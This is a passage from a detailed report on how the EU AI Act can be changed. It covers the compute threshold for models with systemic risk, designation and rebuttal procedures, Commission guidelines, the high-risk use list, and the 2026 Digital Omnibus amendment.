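The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's case on 10 September 2025. It held that the Commission was entitled to conclude that some gas and nuclear activities can contribute substantially to limiting climate change, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). Enerdata reports that the court accepted the Commission's treatment of nuclear power as having near-zero emissions and noted that other low-carbon sources were not yet available on a sufficient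 scale. The court also backed the Commission on bioenergy and wind power that day, according to Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*.

A government that loses the vote on a compute threshold is therefore unlikely to overturn the change in court. The taxonomy act was far more divisive than a new threshold would be, and the AI Act expressly directs the Commission to update the threshold. A lawsuit would also be slow. The gas and nuclear rules had applied for more than two and a half years before the judgment, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time.

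### Influence without a veto

Political scientists have long suspected that the veto mainly affects the informal negotiations before a vote, as Kaeding and Stack (2016) argue in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*. The Commission will often change a draft to avoid a public defeat. Governments and members of Parliament would rather obtain a concession than spend months organising a majority on a technical question.

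The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on theory and on experience in the United States, where Congress had a similar veto until 1983. Kaeding acknowledges that such influence is very hard to observe. His clearest examples come from disputes over animal testing and seatbelts for children on planes, under an older EU procedure. Parliamentary committees drafted objections, then withdrew them after the Commission indicated it would make the changes they wanted in a later revision. But a parliamentary committee has a better chance of gathering a majority than a single government does.

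**Expert consultation** is France's first formal opportunity to challenge the evidence, propose another number or ask for a longer transition. French officials can also use the meetings of national experts to find out which other governments share their doubts. The Commission can safely continue if only France objects, but it has reason to worry about a veto if 15 or more delegations do.

Governments do not seem to regard consultation as a good substitute for a vote. In a 2016 agreement, the Commission promised to consult national experts, partly to reassure the Council about delegated acts. According to the European Parliament's report, the Council has still kept pressing for implementing acts, as it did over the compute threshold in 2023.

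The AI Board only advises, and France's large population gives it no formal advantage there. The board is more useful for building an alliance, because the same national officials meet regularly and can prepare a common position long before the Commission adopts anything.

**Direct pressure on the Commission** has the best record, as the taxonomy dispute shows. A president or minister can discuss the threshold with the Commission's leadership, whereas experts at a meeting discuss only the draft before them. Because there is no deadline for an update, a government that opposes a lower number may only need to persuade the Commission to wait, and no one would vote on that decision.

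France cannot credibly **threaten to revoke the Commission's power** on its own, because the Council needs 20 member states to revoke a delegation, the same number it needs to object to an act. The European Parliament and the Council have also shown little interest in taking powers back, and their 2026 amendment gave the Commission more delegated powers.

**Trading one file against another** can give a single government more power. Some EU decisions, such as the long-term budget, need unanimity, so any state can veto them. The European Parliament's report describes how one member state lifted its veto on additional money for Ukraine in return for a procedure that gave the Council control over the payments. France could in principle make a similar demand about the compute threshold, but it would have to want that more than anything else it could get for lifting a veto. This is unlikely because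 the threshold affects so few companies.

Governments with a blocking minority can also bargain over the contents of a single law. In December 2023, negotiators provisionally agreed on a law requiring large companies to check their supply chains for abuses. The Council did not reach a qualified majority for it until March 2024, after Parliament had accepted a narrower scope. Opponents of a delegated act rarely have this leverage, because the act takes effect if the Council cannot agree to object.

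These forms of influence make up for much of France's lack of formal power to prevent a lower threshold. The Commission would have to start the process, defend its evidence before national experts and confront a large member state over a change that few other governments have demanded. It might well decide that the change was not worth the dispute. If it went ahead anyway, France would have little chance of stopping it in the Council.

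A higher threshold is harder to obtain by pressure alone, because the Commission has to be willing to act. If it adopted an increase, France and Germany would probably find enough allies to keep the Council from blocking it, and the main risk would be an objection from Parliament. The threshold is still 10^25, more than a year after the two governments reportedly began asking for a higher one.

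## How can coverage change while the number stays the same?

The Commission can move models into or out of the upper tier without changing the 10^25 threshold. It can designate a model below the threshold, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it does not belong in the tier. It can also revise its guidelines on what makes a model general-purpose, which computing counts toward the threshold and who is responsible for a modified model. Parliament and the Council cannot veto any of these steps.

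### Designating a model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. Some concern the number of parameters, the training data and the compute used to train the model. Others concern what the model can do, including the inputs and outputs it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The rest concern its reach among businesses and other users.

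The annex gives the criteria no weights or minimum scores. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's online copy of the Act's rules on AI models, calls for "an overall assessment". The European Commission says in a 2026 FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with modest compute because it works well as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own.

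The annex contains one numerical presumption, about a model's reach. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and the model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU. That exceeds the annex's figure of 10,000, so the Commission may presume that the model has a high impact on the EU market. The developer has no extra duties yet, because the presumption settles only one criterion and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

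It is uncertain whether reach alone could justify a designation. The words "or an impact" suggest that it could. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating an efficient model that matches the leading models in capability. The reach criterion also suits open models poorly, because businesses can download them without registering.

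The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify. In that case, the upper-tier duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for not notifying. After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the provider.

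An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. That means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, so a few worried experts cannot trigger one alone. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It may request documents, evaluate the model, demand safety measures, or close the alert without acting.

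The two-week limit applies to this initial response, but the Act sets no deadline for designating the model. After an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board before using its investigative powers, so governments would learn of the case early, but they have no vote on it.

### The right to be heard and later reassessment

A designation is an individual decision, so Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the provider the right to be heard before the Commission makes it. The article also gives the provider access to its file, except for other parties' confidential information.

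The provider must wait at least six months after the designation before asking for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027, the provider could apply from 1 August. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 November, the provider could apply again from 1 May 2028.

The most promising new reason would often be that other developers had released much better models. The Commission does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, so a model can lose that status without changing. An error in the original decision is not a new reason, so the provider would have to contest it in the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

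### Has the Commission designated any model?

The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025, but its pages show no sign that it has done so. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's online text of that article links to no list, and its FAQ names no designated model.

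Unofficial reports of designations in 2026 do not prove that the Commission designated any model. They may wrongly describe the presumption, which applies without any decision, as designation. The Commission could also have designated a model without announcing it, and only the missing list would show whether it did.

The Commission has had little reason to rush designations. A designation before August 2026 would have created duties it could not yet enforce, and many leading models were already above the threshold. The AI Office also prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient.

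### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but must base its argument on its model's specific characteristics. It would usually argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it does not match the most advanced models.

The burden of proof is on the provider, whose evidence must manifestly call the presumption into question. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that may affect capability, such as the model's architecture, training data, training methods, use of tools and context length (how much text it can process at once).

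The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations is only 20% over and used about a fortieth of Grok 4's training compute, so weak benchmark results would make its developer's case plausible. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations would find that case much harder to make.

A provider may instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The provider cannot rely on safety measures to show this, because the model would have to be free of systemic risk without them. If a model could explain how to make a biological weapon but a filter blocked the answers, the Commission would still count the risk as present and treat the filter as part of the provider's duty to reduce it.

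The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria for a rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary. It also notes that it is hard for a provider to show that unexpected abilities have not emerged and will not emerge later. This is hardest before training, when the provider may already have to notify the Commission and has only forecasts.

Under the 2026 FAQ, the Commission may now consider evidence that arrives after the notification, which eases this problem. If the evidence is uncertain, the Commission's decision may set conditions for a future reassessment. A provider could therefore submit forecasts first and test results once training is complete.

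The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and the Act sets no deadline for its decision. A provider about to release a model would have to evaluate it and assess its risks even if the Commission later accepted the rebuttal. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. An eligible open-source developer would also regain its exemption from the documentation duties. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

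Successful rebuttals could shrink the tier much as a higher threshold would. As the leading models improve, more providers with models just above 10^25 can argue that those models have fallen behind. But the Act treats a successful rebuttal as an exception. If most new models above the threshold qualified for that exception, that would be a strong argument for changing the number.

Rebuttal also works less well for a model that was advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since aged. Providers can request reassessment every six months for models designated under Annex XIII, but not for those that entered the tier through the presumption. Under the FAQ, the Commission has some room to consider later evidence, but the provider has no clear right to a new decision.

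### What the guidelines cover

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines affect coverage before the compute threshold is applied, by interpreting which models are general-purpose. Only general-purpose models can belong to either tier, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations solely to forecast the weather would be in neither. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, another law firm's analysis, predicts litigation over whether particular models are general enough.

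The Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, up from 10^22 in the draft. The Commission started from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose, and estimated how much compute such models usually take. Several examples behind the draft figure were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which the Commission later considered unrepresentative. The eight examples in the final version range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

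This tenfold change took less than three months, from the start of the consultation on 22 April to publication on 18 July. It changed which models the rules cover but did not affect the upper tier. The law firm Orrick compares the two versions in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) and expects the guidelines to keep changing with technology.

The rules for counting compute can directly affect which models fall in the upper tier. Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they merge existing models, they must add up the compute that went into each. They may leave out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change.

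Distillation shows how much depends on these exclusions. Suppose a small model takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train, plus 10^24 to generate private training data with a larger model. Under the current rules, the total is 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If the larger model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and the Commission started counting those too, the total would be 4.9 × 10^25. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as already counting the larger model's training compute, but the guidelines' annex expressly excludes it.

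A recital of the Act limits how far the counting rules can change, because it lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as part of the total training compute. A court could disregard guidelines that left out fine-tuning.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did.

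Take an original model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the model is in the upper tier, and a third of its compute is 8 × 10^24. Two companies continue training it on new text:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| New training text | 6.5 trillion tokens | 6.8 trillion tokens |
| Compute for the modification | 7.8 × 10^24 | 8.16 × 10^24 |
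| Share of the original compute | 32.5% | 34% |
| Provider of a new model? | No | Yes |
| If the original compute is unknown | Yes | Yes |

Company A has no duties as a model provider. Company B used less than 5% more text, but its model enters the upper tier because the original model was already in it. Company B must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the safety and security duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary only need to cover the modification.

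The last row follows from a fallback rule for companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. If the original is in the upper tier, they use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and both companies are well above that. Company A would therefore avoid the duties only if it could find out the original's compute. The fallback is tied to Article 51, so it would change automatically if the Commission amended the threshold.

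Few companies modify models on this scale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. DLA Piper objects that it has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The estimate for DeepSeek's R1 supports the objection. If post-training took 20% of the total compute, it used only a quarter as much as the rest of the training, yet it greatly improved the model's reasoning. Another company doing the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

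The rule also leaves a gap near the threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to someone else's model of 8 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the company added only 31% of the original compute, so the test does not count it as a provider, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. The guidelines leave unclear who should notify the Commission. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the company as the provider if the model had changed significantly.

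### What the 2026 FAQ clarifies

The AI Office compiled the FAQ from questions that companies and others sent in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The FAQ has the same compute figures and one-third rule as the guidelines. Apart from the more flexible treatment of rebuttals, its most useful clarification is about new versions of existing models.

The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a new version can inherit an old one's transition period. A provider that launched a model in June 2025 could retrain it extensively, release it under a new name in January 2027 and still have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because providers often keep the details of pre-training secret.

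The same interpretation can also widen coverage. Later training adds to the original total, so a model released below 10^25 operations can cross the threshold through updates. Its provider must track the total for as long as it develops the model.

The FAQ also confirms that undesignated models below the threshold are free of the upper-tier duties. This is more lenient than a literal reading of Article 51, which places any model with high-impact capabilities in the upper tier, regardless of its training compute. Under that reading, a developer whose efficient model matched the leading models would arguably have the duties even before designation. The Commission's reading gives such developers certainty, but it leaves designation as the main way to cover capable small models.

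### Comparing the routes

The table compares these routes with a delegated act that changes the threshold itself.

| Route | Speed | Legal force | Court challenge | Governments' formal say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | No deadline | Binds one provider | The provider or a member state can sue | No vote |
| Decision on a rebuttal | No deadline | Binds one provider | The provider or a member state can sue | No vote |
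| Guidelines | 87 days from consultation to publication in 2025 | Not binding on companies | Difficult to challenge directly | Comments through the AI Board |
| FAQ | Can change at any time | Not binding | Difficult to challenge directly | None |
| Delegated act | About 9 to 18 months | Binds all providers | The provider's standing may be disputed; a member state can sue | 20 states with 65% of the population can object |

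Designation is the route most open to legal challenge, because the Commission addresses the decision to a particular provider, which then has reason to sue. The court would probably respect the Commission's technical judgement, as it did in the gas and nuclear case, but it would check that the Commission had heard the provider, considered the criteria and given adequate reasons. A designation also covers only one model, so the Commission would have to repeat the work for every efficient model it wanted in the tier.

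Companies can rarely challenge guidelines directly, because guidelines create no legal duties. They can instead wait for a decision that relies on the guidelines and argue in court that the Commission has misread the Act. The guidelines still have practical force because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and EU courts generally expect it to follow its own published rules or explain why it has not.

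Governments have less formal influence over these routes than over a delegated act. The Commission showed the AI Board a version of the guidelines on 30 June 2025, 18 days before publication, and no government could have blocked the final text. If the Commission designated a French developer's model, France could support the company's arguments and later sue, but it could not call a vote in the Council. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, governments that wanted strict coverage could not veto the decision. They might not hear of it, since Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish such decisions.

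## How can the list of high-risk uses be changed?

The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list, or remove them, by the same kind of delegated act that changes the compute threshold, but the conditions are stricter. A new use must belong to an area that the list already covers, and the Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses significant risks. Changes to the list can also affect many more companies. The threshold concerns a few dozen models from about a dozen developers, while any small firm that sells a CV-sorting program will have to follow the high-risk rules once they apply.

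### Adding a use

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses, and only those count as high-risk. A program that books meeting rooms for employees relates to employment, but it matches none of the listed uses, so it isn't high-risk.

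Article 7, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, lets the Commission add or modify uses on two conditions. The systems must be intended for one of the eight areas, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equivalent to that of systems already on the list.

The second condition does not specify which listed use a new one must be compared with. Annex III ranges from software that assigns pupils to schools to software that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The Commission can meet the condition fairly easily if a new use has to match only the risk of the least risky entry, but it needs much stronger evidence if the new use has to match the risk of a typical one.

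The Commission must take eleven criteria into account when it compares the risks. Several describe the system: its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how far it acts without a human who could overrule it. Others concern the harm, including how severe it could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it can easily be reversed. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected can avoid the system and whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses it. It weighs all this against the system's benefits and any protection that other EU laws already provide.

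The article does not weight the criteria. The Commission also does not have to wait for proven harm, because documented allegations submitted to national authorities can count as evidence of significant concern.

### A new use in employment

Suppose warehouses begin to use AI that sets the working pace for a whole shift based on the volume of orders, without measuring any individual worker. The employment entries in Annex III cover recruitment, decisions on the terms of employment, promotion and dismissal, task allocation based on personal behaviour or traits, and performance monitoring. The system probably falls outside the list, although a lawyer could argue that the pace of work is one of the terms of employment.

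The first condition is easy to meet, because the area's full heading includes workers' management. For the second, the Commission could point to injury reports from warehouses that use the system. Workers cannot opt out of the pace without risking their jobs, they have less power than their employer, and the Act does not treat harm to health as easily reversible. The employer's best reply would be that EU workplace safety law already limits these risks. If the Commission found that this law did not prevent the injuries, it could add the use to the list by delegated act.

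The Commission could also modify the existing entry on allocating tasks so that it no longer depended on personal behaviour or traits. That would cover the warehouse system, but also harmless scheduling tools. The Commission would have to show an equivalent risk for those too, so a separate, narrowly worded entry would be safer.

### A use outside the eight areas

A companion chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers every evening and adapts to their moods might do serious harm to a vulnerable group, so it could score highly on many of the eleven criteria. But companionship is not one of the eight areas. The chatbot would not fall under biometrics either, because the draft classification guidelines of May 2026 treat how a person types as biometric data, but not what they write. Unless the chatbot qualifies as high-risk under product law, for instance as a medical device, the Commission cannot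 add it to the list on its own, however strong the evidence.

Adding companionship as a ninth area would require a new law, which governments can block more easily than a delegated act. *Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend the existing area headings or add new ones, but the report does not itself change them.

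Some uses are hard to place under a heading. Software that screens tenants for private landlords is not on the list, but the fifth heading covers access to "essential private services", and the Commission might add the software by arguing that rented housing is one. Landlords could reply that the entries under that heading concern services such as credit and insurance, and that the Commission was creating a new area. If a court agreed with them, it would annul the addition.

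### Removing a use

To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses any significant risk, judged by the same eleven criteria. The removal must also not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

The second requirement refers to EU law as a whole, so another law can compensate for the duties that end whenever a use is removed. If the EU adopted strict rules on credit scoring elsewhere, for example, the Commission could argue that borrowers would be just as well protected without the AI Act. It would still have to show that the use no longer posed significant risks, but the other law would support that argument too, because existing safeguards are among the criteria.

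The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the conditions for removing a use to amending one as well. Article 7 mentions modifying only in the paragraph on additions, which contains no ban on lowering protection. The guidelines' reading is still the better one, since otherwise the Commission could narrow an entry until it covered almost nothing, without formally removing it. For example, it could rewrite the credit scoring entry to cover only very large loans.

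### Changing the exemptions

A system can match a listed use and still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the matter.
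- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as performance at work, reliability or financial situation.

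Article 6(6) lets the Commission relax the exemptions by adding or modifying a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to tighten the exemptions by deleting a condition if it has equally solid evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection.

Under Article 6(8), such a change also may not lower the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides. This test is narrower than the one for removing a use, because it does not count protection under other EU laws. A new condition exempting software that removes names from job applications might pass if the evidence showed that the software did not affect who was hired. A condition exempting software that ranks applicants would fail, because the ranking influences the decision.

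The Commission also cannot change the profiling rule. Its power covers only the subparagraph that contains the four conditions, and the profiling rule is in the next one. Many of the most valuable commercial systems on the list, including those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, profile people by evaluating their personal characteristics, so their providers would need a new law to obtain an exemption.

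### The yearly review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need to change, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission notes that this duty applies even before the high-risk rules do. The Commission has published such a report, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice of 5 June on the Portuguese government's digital portal. The report sets out the legal framework, the method and the contributions the Commission received.

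The review has not led to a change in Annex III so far. When the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the Act a month later, they postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the list of uses. They added two bans, one on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material, and the amendment's preamble mentions the duty to keep the banned practices under review. The Commission could not have added these bans alone, because none of its delegated powers covers them.

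The postponement makes it unclear when the Commission can start using its power to change the list. Article 7, which contains the power, belongs to a part of the Act that now applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The legislature made one exception in that part, for the duty to publish guidelines, which suggests that the power has to wait as well. However, Article 97 grants the power from August 2024, and the Commission's draft guidelines describe it as already existing. The uncertainty has little practical importance, because the Commission can prepare a delegated act in the meantime and an addition to the list would create no high-risk duties before December 2027.

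### What the draft guidelines change in practice

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, indicated that the guidelines needed more work to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The draft appeared on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 June. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

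Their most far-reaching passage concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which the European Commission infers from everything the provider publishes, including instructions, terms of service and advertising. If these present a system as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats it as intended for those uses too. Forbidding CV screening in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product.

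A literal reading of this would make many popular chatbots high-risk without any change to Annex III. In practice, it may mainly change how companies describe their products. A provider can stay outside the high-risk rules by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials. A customer that then turns the chatbot into a tool for screening applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take over the duties.

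The draft also limits the exemptions. Having a human make the final decision does not take a system off the list. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a manager's decision. Software may sort school applications by the year group applied for, but it no longer performs a narrow procedural task once it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful".

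Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. For example, one AI agent might extract data from job applications, a second might compare each candidate with the job description, and a third might send out invitations. The first might be exempt by itself, but the European Commission would assess all three together because they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

In one example from the draft, a company uses AI to check whether recent hiring decisions depart from its usual pattern. This could qualify for an exemption under the third condition, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. That counts as profiling, which cancels the exemption and makes the system high-risk.

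Elsewhere the draft keeps the category narrow. A system that assesses only the creditworthiness of companies is not high-risk. In the section on elections, an app that recommends a party to a voter is high-risk, but a social media feed that happens to include political content is not, nor is a tool that drafts slogans for a party to review. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* concludes that the Commission resisted pressure to read the category expansively. That is convincing for consumer products, since most smart-home appliances stay outside the category, but less so for general-purpose systems, which the draft includes unless their providers take steps to exclude high-risk uses.

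As with the guidelines on models, Parliament and the Council have no veto over any of this. A provider that disagrees can keep its own classification until a national authority overrules it, but it risks a fine if the authority finds that it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

### Comparison with the threshold power

| Change | Choice or duty | Main condition | Explicit bar on lowering protection |
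|---|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the compute threshold | Duty, when necessary | The threshold must reflect the state of the art | No |
| Add a high-risk use | Choice | An existing area and a risk equivalent to that of listed uses | No |
| Remove a high-risk use | Choice | No significant risk remains | Yes, under EU law as a whole |
| Add or relax an exemption | Choice | Concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk | Yes, under the AI Act |
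| Delete an exemption | Duty, when necessary | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection requires it | Yes, under the AI Act |

The Commission has much more freedom to narrow the Act by raising the compute threshold than by removing uses from the high-risk list. Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would put most of the models with a published compute estimate below it, without the Commission having to show that any of them was safe. To remove even one use from the list, the Commission would have to show that it no longer posed a significant risk.

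The Commission's powers over the threshold and the list are more evenly matched for widening the Act, but the power over the list suits it better. The conditions for lowering the threshold are looser on paper, but the Commission's reading of "state of the art" currently favours a higher threshold. To add a use to the list within the eight areas, the Commission needs evidence of risk, and even a simple program can qualify if it does enough harm.

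A government that wants a shorter list therefore has little to gain from asking the Commission for a delegated act. Parliament and the Council can delete a use by passing a new law, without being bound by Article 7.

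## Which changes need a new law, and what happened when the Act was reopened?

The Commission can amend only those parts of the AI Act for which Article 97 gives it delegated powers. Changing anything else, such as the duties of model providers, the banned practices or the dates when rules start to apply, requires a new law under the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council have amended the Act this way once, with the Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026. That amendment took about eight months and did not change the compute threshold.

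### What a delegated act cannot do

| Subject | Possible by delegated act | Needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier for models | Move the compute threshold, add benchmarks, update the designation criteria | Change the tier's duties, exempt small companies, create a third tier |
| High-risk uses | Add or remove uses within the eight areas, adjust the exemptions | Add a ninth area, change the profiling rule |
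| High-risk duties | Update the required documentation; since 2026, limit duties that product law already covers | Add, delete or rewrite a duty |
| Banned practices | Nothing | Add, change or lift a ban |
| Definitions | Nothing | Change any of them |
| Start dates | Nothing | Postpone them or bring them forward |

A delegated act can move a model from one tier to the other, but it cannot change what either tier requires. Suppose a small developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and its government thinks the developer should test the model but that it cannot afford the security duties. The Commission could not remove the security duties alone. If it raised the threshold above 2 × 10^25, it would remove all four extra duties, both for this developer and for every other developer whose model falls between the old and new thresholds.

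Stricter rules for the largest models, such as outside testing before release for those trained with more than 10^27 operations, would also need a new law. The Commission believes it could add further thresholds under Article 51(3), but models that crossed them would fall into the same upper tier, with the same duties.

The Commission's inability to change start dates by delegated act caused the most trouble in practice. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by 2025 the technical standards for those systems were late. The Commission could not promise leniency instead, because national authorities enforce the rules for most of these systems.

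A new law can also expand the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, where product legislation already protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act. It can then limit that duty. For example, if the rules on medical devices already required equally strict risk management, a manufacturer might no longer have to follow both sets of rules. These limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

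### The reviews that could lead to a proposal

The Commission can propose an amendment at any time. Besides the yearly review of the high-risk list and the banned practices, Article 112 obliges it to consider the question on fixed dates:

- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on the high-risk areas, the transparency rules and the system of supervision. By the same date it must also evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
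- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it reports on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
- By 2 August 2031, it assesses how enforcement has worked.

None of these reviews is specifically about the compute threshold, though the 2029 report could cover it. The Commission does not have to propose a new law after a review. A law proposed in August 2028 could enter into force in April 2029 if it passed as quickly as the 2026 amendment, or in late 2031 if it took as long as the original Act.

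The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment as part of a general programme to reduce companies' administrative costs, not as a result of any of these reviews. It made the proposal before the high-risk rules had begun to apply.

The next proposal could come before 2028. The Commission is preparing a "digital fitness check", a study of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, says the check is planned for the first quarter of 2027. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* suggests it may lead to broader deregulation.

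### From proposal to law

The proposal the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 aimed mainly to delay the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, considers this the more important cause of the delay. She points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can show compliance without using the standards, but the law cannot work without national authorities. Governments therefore needed the extra time partly because they were late themselves.

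In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for a delay of a year or more, since a shorter delay was an obvious alternative.

The Council agreed on its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The full Parliament voted on 26 March, according to a timeline published by Mondaq. The table compares the main positions in the two mandates, as summarised by Mondaq.

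| Issue | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Linked to the availability of standards | December 2027 and August 2028 | December 2027 and August 2028 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Abolish | Keep, but simplify | Keep, but simplify | Kept and simplified |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | If necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary |
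| Teaching staff about AI | A task for governments and the Commission | A task for governments and the Commission | A weaker duty for companies | A weaker duty for companies |
| Sexual images made without consent | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| AI in regulated products | No exemption | Guidance on overlapping rules | Product law takes priority | Machinery moves to product law |

Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission on several points. They agreed with each other on so much that a quick deal looked likely, but the issue in the last row of the table nearly prevented one.

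Negotiators met for about twelve hours on 28 April without reaching a deal, then agreed on one on 7 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

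### Germany's campaign for industrial AI

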